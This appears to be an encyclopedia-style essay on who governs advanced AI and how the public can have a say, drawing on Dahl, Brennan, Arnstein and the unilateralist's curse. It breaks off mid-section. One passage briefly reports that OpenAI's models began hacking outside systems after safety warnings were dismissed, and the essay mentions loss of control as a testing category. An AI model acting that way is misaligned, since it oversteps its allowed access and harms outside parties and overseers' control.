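# Public Participation in Governing Transformative Technology: Who Decides, and How People Without Power Are Represented

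## Who decides now, and what it means to have a say

Public participation in governing transformative technology is the practice of involving ordinary people in decisions about technologies that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main case today, and nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are earlier ones. Political theorists have long asked who has the right to decide for everyone else. There is also the practical question of how people without office, capital or technical standing can be heard. AI has made both questions more pressing because a few companies make most of the decisions, and those decisions affect billions of people.

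Dario Amodei, one of the people who make those decisions, is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In an interview broadcast on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025, he told Anderson Cooper he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the choices about AI. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as quoted in Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025). Amodei also asked for more regulation in the interview, and Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) remarked that he wanted the kind Anthropic could afford. The clip circulated again in November 2026, and Townhall (2026), a conservative American site, mistook the interview for a new one.

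Nobody elects surgeons or car designers, and being unelected is not objectionable by itself. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide more for other people than they do, and with less oversight.

### Who makes the main choices

Companies decide what to build. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. Universities and governments produced the rest.

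Companies also largely decide how fast to go. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, publicly backed him, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei told Cooper in a second interview, on CNN, that the technology "belongs to all of us", but the debate took place among the few people who could slow the industry down. An elected politician, President Trump, also weighed in, vowing on 29 September not to "stifle" the technology.

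The values that guide a model's behavior come from a document its developer writes. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and published a new one for Claude in January 2026. A small internal team wrote it, with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts, according to Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, designs citizens' assemblies and so has a position to defend. She objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing the document. OpenAI works in much the same way. Altman said in a 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson that philosophers and ethicists inform the company's "model spec", but that he and the board make the final decision. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he added, according to Fortune (2025). It is hard to see how most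 people could do that. The board can dismiss him and a customer can cancel a subscription, but someone who never used the product and loses a job to it can do neither.

The remaining decision is whether to release a model. In May 2026 American officials extended their pre-release testing arrangement, which already covered Anthropic and OpenAI, to Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By August the White House was drafting a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only participating companies would know the details. At the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to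 CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The states had done more, and Rogelberg counted 38 that had adopted transparency and safety measures.

The clearest picture of the whole arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new official term for AI in general. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The signatories promised four layers of control:

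1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for instance for dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

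An outside auditor adds a check, since until now developers have mostly assessed their own work. But the company hires the auditor, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the board answers to the company's owners, so none of them answers to the public. It is also unclear whether internal checks are enough. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", and its text acknowledges that laws may follow.

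### Legitimacy, participation, representation, deliberation

Writers on this subject use four words constantly and not always in the same sense.

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. It differs from popularity, since a legislature can have the right to levy a tax that most people hate. Having many customers doesn't confer it either. Some 300,000 businesses were using Claude when Cooper interviewed Amodei, which shows that they found it useful but doesn't give Anthropic the right to decide for people who never bought it. People often confuse legitimacy with acceptance. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a crisis of legitimacy, but its evidence is Americans' collapsing trust in the federal government and in technology executives, which is a measure of acceptance. Better poll numbers would not give Altman a mandate. Legitimacy also differs from competence,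 as Townhall's commentary on the interview insists, because a vote can give someone the right to rule without any skill at it.

Participation means people taking part in a decision themselves, with anything from a chance to comment to binding power. Daly proposes that before a school board signs a contract for an AI system, it should publish a plain account of what data the system needs and who can suspend it, give the people affected time to object, and then explain which objections changed the contract. A parent who objected would be participating, even if the board signed anyway.

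Representation means speaking or deciding on behalf of others. A senator who votes on an AI bill represents a state because its voters chose her. A member of a citizens' assembly represents people in a looser sense, in that he was chosen by lottery and resembles some of them. Many of the experts and campaigners who say what humanity wants from AI have appointed themselves as representatives, and nobody can vote them out, though they may be right.

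Deliberation means weighing reasons and evidence together before deciding, and people can participate without it. Landemore describes two corporate exercises that show the difference. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to deliberate about harassment in virtual reality. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, in a single week, how they use AI and what they hope for from it. Anthropic reached more than ten times as many people, but it interviewed them one at a time, so none of them had to answer another person's objection.

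### Having a say and having someone look after you

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it "benefits society". Landemore objects that society appears in the statement "as a beneficiary, not as a participant".

Having a say is different from having one's interests looked after, and a person can have either without the other. A trustee may manage a child's inheritance well while the child has no say in it, and a voter on the losing side has had a say but may still end up worse off. CBS News counted about 60 research teams at Anthropic in late 2025 working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI. Even if those teams looked after the public's interests as well as anyone could, the public would still have no say.

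People disagree about whether having a say matters when others decide well. Some value it only as a means, because those who decide for others tend to forget them, and a vote or a seat at the table is a reminder. On this view, people with a reliable guardian would not need a say, so the question is whether reliable guardians exist. Others think adults have a claim to help settle the terms they live under, however well someone else might settle them. Evidence about results can do much to persuade the first group but hardly affects the second, so it helps to know which view someone holds before arguing with them.

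### Arnstein's ladder

People can also have more or less of a say. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen involvement in American federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, set out the best-known scale in 1969. Her ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs in three bands, and each higher rung gives people more power over the outcome. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue for a "right to AI" in *Position* and apply Arnstein's ladder to AI.

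The bottom band of Arnstein's ladder, non-participation, has two rungs, manipulation and therapy. On these rungs, officials try to educate people or "cure" them of their views, and call it involvement. The American framework for vetting models belongs at this end, because the White House did not plan even to tell people what was going on, which is the lowest rung of the next band. The fit is imperfect, since Arnstein was describing sham involvement and here nobody offered the public any involvement.

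Tokenism, the middle band, runs from informing through consultation to placation. People hear about the decision and may speak, but those in charge can ignore them. Meta's forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 sit on the consultation rung. Each gathered more than 1,000 people from several countries to discuss questions such as how open chatbots should be with their users, and Meta kept the power to decide. The exercises in which developers have asked the public for principles to put into a model's constitution sit on the same rung. Even excellent discussion does not move a forum up the ladder, because the ladder measures how much power participants have.

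Citizen power, the top band, consists of partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Examples in AI are scarce. Mushkani and colleagues report that ordinary practice leaves users at informing or consultation "at best". The clearest case of citizen power is a binding local vote on a data centre, a large computer installation where developers train and run models, because residents can vote to stop its construction. However, they have no influence over the model, which the company can train somewhere else.

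That case shows a limit of the ladder, which ranks how much power people have but ignores how much the decision matters. Full control over a planning permit therefore ranks above modest influence on what a chatbot used by a billion people will do. A higher rung may not always be better, either. Mushkani and colleagues propose a four-tier version for AI, which rises from mere consumers, through company-led and government-controlled systems, to citizen control. A defender of parliaments would reject the order of the top two tiers, arguing that citizens exercise control by electing a government.

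### The people without influence

Non-elite groups here are people living now who hold no office, capital or technical position that gives them influence over the technology. Five such groups come up repeatedly.

Users are by far the largest group. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's and Meta's assistants have audiences of similar size, by Landemore's figures. Users can leave, which gives them some influence, but Daly points out that they choose freely only among the options on the screen and have almost no say in what those options are.

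Workers displaced by AI cannot escape its effects by giving up the product, because they may never have used it. Amodei told CBS that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, though this is a forecast, and some in Silicon Valley accuse him of overhyping the risks.

Data workers label the examples that models learn from, rate the models' answers and screen out violent or abusive material. Many are contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Few people outside the companies see more closely how a model learns to behave, but these workers apply instructions that someone else wrote.

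Neighbours of data centres live with the building, its noise and its demand for water and power. Data centres' electricity use worldwide rose 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity use overall, according to International Energy Agency figures that Daly cites. These neighbours can at least press a town council or county board.

People in countries without frontier developers have the fewest ways to influence AI governance. They include most of the global majority (the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), and they cannot vote for the governments that oversee the leading companies. The models may also reflect their values poorly. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth.

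The groups overlap, and a data worker in Nairobi may belong to four of them. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, but this principle is itself disputed.

Six views compete over who should decide:

- Developers and experts should, because they understand the systems and can act in time.
- Elected governments should, because voters can remove them.
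- The whole public should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Citizens' assemblies should, because a lottery can produce a body that resembles the population and has time to think.
- The public should help write the principles by which developers train their models.
- Affected communities should organise and win power of their own, because those who hold it seldom hand it over unasked.

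## The case for leaving decisions to developers and experts

People who would leave the main decisions about AI to developers and experts make four arguments. They say that experts understand the systems and the public doesn't, and that a developer that stops to consult people loses to one that doesn't. They also say that customers already approve of AI by using it, and that if the public had voted on past inventions, it would have stopped many useful ones. These arguments don't all support giving power to the same people. The argument from competence applies as much to a government scientist as to Sam Altman, while the argument from customers favours whichever company sells the most, even if its staff are incompetent.

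### Competence

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, presents the argument from competence fairly before recommending a mix of expert and public control. She starts from *Le goût du vrai*, a book by the French physicist and philosopher Étienne Klein. Scientists find out what is true by testing, and a majority vote can't change the result. If most of a country believed that a certain model could not help anyone make a pathogen, that belief would not make the model any less dangerous. Democracy also gives every voice equal weight, whereas getting a technical question right means giving more weight to people who know more. Outsiders often mistake ordinary disagreements among scientists for a sign that nobody knows anything.

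She argues that AI makes all this harder because the public hears exaggerated threats and promises, and because the technology moves faster than democratic bodies do. The last part of the argument is that the people most likely to be right should decide the first time, because a bad decision about a dangerous system may leave no chance to correct it, whereas a parliament can repeal a bad tax the next year.

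Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' judgement took precedence over public opinion on lockdowns. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but their expertise could not settle how many weeks of school were worth giving up to prevent them. Elected governments generally had to decide that.

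### Dahl and the guardians

The American political theorist Robert Dahl examined the argument from competence in its strongest case, nuclear strategy. In a 1953 essay excerpted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. The main reasons were that officials could not openly debate secrets they were keeping from the Soviet Union, and that a president with minutes to answer an attack could not consult anybody. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren traces the conflict between nuclear strategy and democracy partly to the weapons themselves and partly to strategists' assumptions about what strategy requires. She concludes that no version of nuclear strategy leaves enough room for democracy.

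Dahl came back to the problem in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. He condensed it that March in a lecture in Santiago, *Las armas nucleares* (1985), before an audience living under Pinochet's military government. Guardianship is his name for rule by those who know best, in the interest of those they rule. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and Dahl also finds it in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. The argument for it runs as follows:

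1. Governing well takes moral understanding (what is good for the community), instrumental knowledge (how the world works and which policies will have which effects) and virtue (the will to pursue the public good and not one's own).
2. On complex questions most people lack some of these, and nobody can reasonably expect them to acquire the technical part.
3. A small minority has all three to a satisfactory degree, or could acquire them with training.
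4. So that minority should rule.

The argument for guardianship is stronger for nuclear weapons than for almost any other subject, because few questions are as complex and none could affect more people. If guardianship fails there, it probably fails elsewhere.

Dahl's main reply is that nuclear policy requires moral understanding as well as technical knowledge. He says policymakers must decide whether nuclear war can ever be justified, whether a country may threaten one to prevent it, when it may use the weapons, which targets it may hit, and when surrender would be better. Physics and strategic theory do not settle these questions. Dahl sees no reason to think that the small circle who made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspects that their specialisation dulled their moral judgment. It was the American Catholic bishops who had recently made the country think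 about the ethics of deterrence, in a 1983 pastoral letter.

A defender of guardianship can answer that those officials were not true guardians, and that the country should find people who combine moral and technical understanding. Dahl doubts that such people exist. People become experts by learning a great deal about one subject, and no science unites moral and technical knowledge across all of policy. He proposes testing anyone who claims to have mastered such a science by asking them to state their policies in a dozen different fields and having specialists in each field mark the answers.

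Even within their own field, he adds, experts depend on assumptions about how the world tends to go, and an ordinary person's belief that whatever can go wrong will go wrong may be a better guide. American planners put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics relying on common sense predicted trouble, and the Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its own missiles, which made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the command centre that would warn of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply. No president knew the combination to the briefcase that held the launch codes, according to the official who looked after it from Johnson's time to Carter's.

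Dahl also uses an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200. When the experimenters described the same options in different words, most people chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. People who know the odds well must still decide how much risk to accept, and they may decide inconsistently.

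The remaining question is whether guardians would be virtuous. Dahl does not object to delegating authority to experts, but under guardianship the people give up their authority and can recover it only by revolution. He quotes Lord Acton on the corrupting effect of power, and John Stuart Mill's claim that people's interests are safe only when they are able and willing to defend them. Mill's point is partly about knowledge. Knowledge of what it is like to work a night shift or live with a polluted well is spread among millions of people, and a guardian would have to collect it from people who had no way to make him listen. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives the example of French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier for the authorities to expose thousands of civilians to radioactive poisoning.

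These replies vary in strength. The point about moral judgement seems decisive against the idea that technical skill alone entitles anyone to rule, but it shows only that experts are no better than others at moral questions, not that the public is good at them. The blunders with warheads and briefcases happened in secret inside a democracy, so they count against secrecy at least as much as against experts. Dahl's historical evidence comes from authoritarian states, which frontier developers do not much resemble. A legislature can still take decisions away from Anthropic or OpenAI by passing a law, so in his terms the public has not given up its authority, although it never delegated that authority to the companies either.

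Dahl concludes that technocrats should be governed and not govern, but this still leaves them plenty of work. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which discusses who should settle the values that AI systems follow, outlines some ways to divide the work between experts and the public. Experts could handle some situations and the public others. Or the public could supply the considerations that matter, and experts could add any it had missed or veto any they thought mistaken. The public's power would then depend on how often the experts used the veto.

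### Rule by the competent

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, failed to understand it or disliked his looks. Voters also impose high-stakes decisions on other people by force, so Brennan thinks those people are likewise entitled to competent decisions made in good faith. He argues that most voters don't meet that standard because a single vote almost never changes an election, which gives people little reason to study the issues. He therefore defends trying out "epistocracy", rule by the knowledgeable, which might mean extra votes for citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or a council of informed citizens with a veto over laws.

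The best-known answer comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's knowledge gives a patient a reason to listen, but it doesn't give the doctor a right to operate on someone who refuses. Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetence removes the right to rule, not that knowledge confers it. Estlund also worries that the people who passed any test would come disproportionately from privileged groups and would overlook other people's interests in ways no test could detect. Brennan answers that badly informed votes don't serve the disadvantaged well either. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, grants that the common objections may not apply when AI governs, but holds that epistocracy would still deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together, even if the knowledgeable always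 decided well.

The jury comparison is awkward for developers because courts dismiss jurors who stand to profit from the verdict, however well they understand the evidence. A frontier developer is in the same position when it judges whether its own model is safe to sell.

### Rivalry

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, defended a version of the rivalry argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted American companies to build as fast as they could so that China would not dominate the technology. The strongest form of the argument appeals to the public's own interests. If someone is going to build very powerful AI, and whoever leads will have the most influence over how it turns out, then a conscientious developer that stops to consult the public will lose that influence to one that cares less. On this view, people who understood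 the situation would not want the conscientious developer to wait for them.

Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, describes and rejects the argument that only the big technology companies have the knowledge, resources and speed to win the race "on our behalf". Nobody authorised the companies to act for the public, and their ability to win does not give them that right. A defender can reply that authorisation can be skipped in an emergency, so the argument depends largely on whether the emergency is real.

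The evidence for an emergency usually comes from the people in the race, and they can be wrong about their rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

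The argument also weakens if rivals can agree to slow down together, as Amodei urged them to do in September 2026. If each developer refuses to wait because the others won't, its refusal gives them a reason to do the same. The argument applies mainly to the pace of development. A company that had to train its next model quickly could still let other people help decide how the model should treat its users. The evidence on how much time consultation takes comes later. And a race between countries doesn't justify leaving decisions to companies in particular, since governments ran the nuclear arms race.

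### What customers can approve

Dmitri Bolt, in his commentary on the *60 Minutes* interview for Townhall, argues that Amodei and Altman should not be elected, because they already answer to a market that "punishes bad risks and rewards useful ones". He thinks AI is "already being driven democratically" by the people who use it, whatever they tell pollsters. Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* makes this view more attractive by criticising a kind of democracy in which the majority finds the true values and then organises everyone's life around them. A market instead lets a devout Christian and an atheist each use an assistant that suits them, without needing the other's permission.

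For private choices this is a real advantage. A person who buys a product shows that it is worth the price to her and that she prefers it to the alternatives, and when millions of people buy, companies learn a lot about what they want. But she can't show some important things this way.

A customer can't speak for people outside the transaction, such as workers who lose their jobs to a product they never bought. She also can't do much about a risk that everyone shares. If she stops using AI because she fears that companies are building it recklessly, she gives up a useful tool and barely reduces the danger. Everyone could prefer a slower pace and still sensibly keep subscribing. So Bolt is wrong to treat people's use of AI as evidence against their stated opinions, because the two don't conflict.

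A customer can't choose whether a company builds an AI system, because it reaches her only after investors have paid for it and engineers have trained it. Her influence also grows with the money she spends, which is reasonable for shoes but hard to defend for decisions about everyone's safety. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that giving more people the use of AI is at best a partial form of democracy, because democracy also requires a fair and equal way of deciding matters of public concern together.

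Bolt himself thinks democracy should decide who holds power and how far it reaches, and that government should regulate the effects of what companies build. If a few companies can impose risks on everybody, the dispute is about how far their power reaches.

### The record of innovation

Bolt also argues that voters would have stopped progress. He writes that fear outweighs everything else and that most people can't imagine beyond what already exists. He supports this with a line about faster horses, often attributed to Henry Ford, but doesn't name any technology that a vote stopped.

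Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes a better case. A market society needs people to pursue ideas that the majority thinks worthless, even though the majority is usually right about them. He imagines a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers. Innovators don't all have to be right if society has many attempts and a way to catch the bad ones.

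That condition limits the argument. Armstrong's counter-example is leaded petrol, which companies sold from the 1920s, when governments had no efficient means of detecting and regulating pollution. The product sold well, so the market didn't catch the error either, and the results were disastrous. Innovators' record also looks better than it is because people remember the mavericks who succeeded. Bostrom and colleagues describe one who failed, Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

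A research field can survive a pause for safety. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The following February, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines, and the work resumed. Scientists imposed the pause on themselves, though, so it offers little evidence of how the public would have voted.

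### Himmelreich's objections to participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who is not an advocate for the companies, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He gives five reasons. The call has weak grounds, because it does not answer any demand for legitimacy. It is redundant, because it overlaps with the ways societies already govern. Participation consumes resources, which leads to injustice. (An evening meeting is harder for a night-shift worker to attend than for a retired lawyer.) Participation is morally short-sighted, because participants will overlook things and create moral problems of their own. And it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

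Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, respond to the claim that the case for participation rests on weak grounds. They think most of its defenders rely too much on better outcomes, and so have no answer if another arrangement produces even better ones. They argue instead that someone who decides for others without listening to them does not treat them as equals, even if the decision is good. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, for whom injustice consists mainly of domination and oppression, and argue that when a system shapes what a group of people can do, the group should share in governing it.

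Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People did not think the algorithm fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after trying out and discussing other divisions, even though 80 percent of the groups then kept the original one. Wielinga and Buijsman think people valued being heard, but acknowledge that they may instead have seen for themselves that the algorithm's division was already the best. Either way, the experiment measured whether people accepted a procedure as fair, not whether it was legitimate, so the argument about equal standing is stronger without it.

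Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken.

Himmelreich's point about redundancy is harder to accept for frontier models than for a city's benefits software, because the American arrangements for testing frontier models before release are voluntary. His answer, to strengthen the institutions, is a good one. He concludes that societies should democratise AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, without asking more people to attend more meetings. This argument favours public authority over developers, so it does not support leaving the decisions with the companies.

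### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues, then all philosophers at Oxford, found a problem that would remain even if every developer were competent and public-spirited. If ten well-meaning developers each have a model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one releases is therefore about 65 percent. With twenty developers, it would be about 88 percent.

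The unilateralist's curse is that a mistaken step becomes more likely as more actors are able to take it alone. If N such actors each have an independent probability p of wrongly approving the step, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This holds even if nobody is greedy or biased towards optimism. A single release is enough, so the most optimistic person decides. The more people there are, the further that person's estimate is likely to be from the truth. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

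Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Developers can pool their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each can also assume it is the most optimistic of the group and demand a larger margin of safety before acting. In their mathematical model, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimated benefit is above 0, one of two actors should wait for 0.54, and one of four should wait for 1. Or the developers can vote. If the ten in the example follow the majority, at least six have to make the same mistake at once, which has a chance of about 1 in 6,800. A vote would also rarely block a safe model. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting one, a majority still approves it 99.8 percent of the time.

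These figures assume that developers make their judgments independently, but real developers do not. They hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and may use the same safety tests. If all ten shared every error, the chance of a bad release would fall from 65 percent to 10, but a vote would also be wrong 10 percent of the time. If they all used one test that missed a danger 5 percent of the time, voting could not bring the error rate below 5 percent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the same point about public opinion, arguing that when most people take their view from one guru, their majority is worth little more than the guru's opinion.

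Developers may also learn from one another's restraint. When any one of several actors can take a risky action alone, it tends to be taken too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that a rational actor would avoid this problem by recognising that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others must think acting is a bad idea. People don't seem to reason like this very reliably. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers and elected policymakers, in which people generally imposed risky events on others too often. Fear of sole blame held them back somewhat, especially when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Frontier developers are also few and know that the stakes are high, which is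 mildly encouraging. But rivalry weakens this restraint, because a developer that expects a competitor to release anyway has less blame to fear.

Armstrong thinks the curse does little harm where society has other protections, as with the malaria drug. He expects it to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI is all three. So even people who fully accept the argument from competence have a reason to oppose letting each company make its own release decisions, as happens now, because competent developers would make fewer mistakes by deciding together.

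Bostrom and colleagues' basic rule gives a vote to those who are able to take the step in question, mainly because these actors are easy to identify. But they also imagine a case in which two of three such actors favour going ahead while nearly all of the millions of people affected are against it, and they think it might be morally better to let the millions vote. They also see a flaw in the narrow vote as a way of getting the right answer, because it excludes people who once judged the step a bad idea and so never developed the means to take it. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who thought that nobody should build such systems and went to work on something else.

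## The case for relying on elected governments

Democracies already have a way to decide questions their citizens disagree on. Citizens elect representatives, who make laws and answer for them at the next election. People who would rely on elected governments to control AI think this procedure, despite its faults, gives those governments a right to decide that no frontier developer, expert committee or citizens' panel has.

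In an election, every adult citizen gets one vote, whether or not she uses ChatGPT, and the winners can cite those votes as the source of their authority. Voters can also take that power back without a revolution, which Dahl thought people ruled by guardians could not do. A panel convened by Meta, or even one drawn by lot, may reach a wiser conclusion than a parliament would, but people who think it was wrong cannot vote it out.

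Governments can also force companies to comply. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier developer, as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that breaks the White House Accord faces none. Karpf also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive warns about commercial incentives. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from their products should not be the only ones deciding how much risk a society accepts.

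A legislature can also make trade-offs that a public forum about chatbots cannot. It sets taxes and funds unemployment benefit, so it can let a technology spread and compensate the people who lose out.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to support domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, according to The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript of an interview with Amodei. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should determine how the military conducts itself, Compact magazine reported.

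Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, took the same side. He told Fortune (2026) that a defence company that overrides elected leaders about whom it will work with is asking for a "corporatocracy". Luckey sells weapons to the government, so he has little to lose by holding this principle. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) that admired Anthropic's stand came close to his view, asking why anyone should trust the company when it could change its mind tomorrow.

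80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) accepts that there is a real conflict between following the process that seems best as a general rule and avoiding the harm the writer thinks it would cause in this case. He sees nothing hypocritical in weighing one against the other.

Anthropic's defenders can also argue, without appealing to outcomes, that an election gives an official the legal powers of an office, not a right to whatever he wants from a supplier. Hegseth spoke for an elected president, but Congress is elected too. Amodei complained that the law had not kept up with the technology. He said Congress needed to act rather than leave a private company and the Pentagon to settle the matter between them, though he added that Congress "doesn't move fast". So the principle that elected governments should decide leaves open which branch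 should do so.

### What Amodei wants from governments

Asked in September 2026 whether he would give up AI to the government, Amodei said he would to "the right combination of governments", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He fears that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about "handing over" AI, but favoured "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. He opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would give up medical cures and other countries would build AI anyway.

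Amodei had been more definite about releases that June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that frontier models should undergo mandatory outside testing and that the government should be able to block the release of an unsafe one, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wants safeguards to stop officials from using this blocking power to reward friends, and thinks neither governments nor companies can safely hold AI without checks.

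He is more reluctant to let legislators shape a model's constitution. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about three "loops" for revising one. Anthropic can train a model and change the text if it dislikes the result. Companies can publish their constitutions and borrow the best parts of each other's after outsiders compare them. The wider public can also contribute, for instance through polls or even "systems of representative government". A law could require every model's constitution to begin with the same section, which would override the rest. "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow," he said, and he also thought such a law would be too rigid. His June essay also describes Congress as slow, comparing it to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

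Garrison Lovely, a journalist, attacked this position in his newsletter Obsolete in November 2026. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that Amodei has in effect answered that question for everyone. He also objects to the timetable. Amodei told CBS that joint governance "would be the work of years", but he has written that very powerful AI could arrive within about a year. On that timetable, governments would join after the companies had made the main decisions. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

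Lovely is a little unfair, since Amodei's June proposal would give a government binding power over releases as soon as it passed. But that power would cover only finished models and only four dangers. Companies would still decide what to build, so Lovely's main objection stands.

The slowness of legislation is a weaker excuse than Amodei suggests. Congress passed a law that lets an agency set technical standards for aircraft and revise them as aircraft change. If AI moves faster than legislation, that is a reason to set up a similar agency for AI early.

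### How governments listen between elections

Much AI policy takes shape between elections, when officials hear from the public mainly through calls for written comment, hearings and advisory bodies. Legislators question witnesses in public at hearings, but they also choose the witnesses. Ministers or agencies usually appoint the members of advisory bodies.

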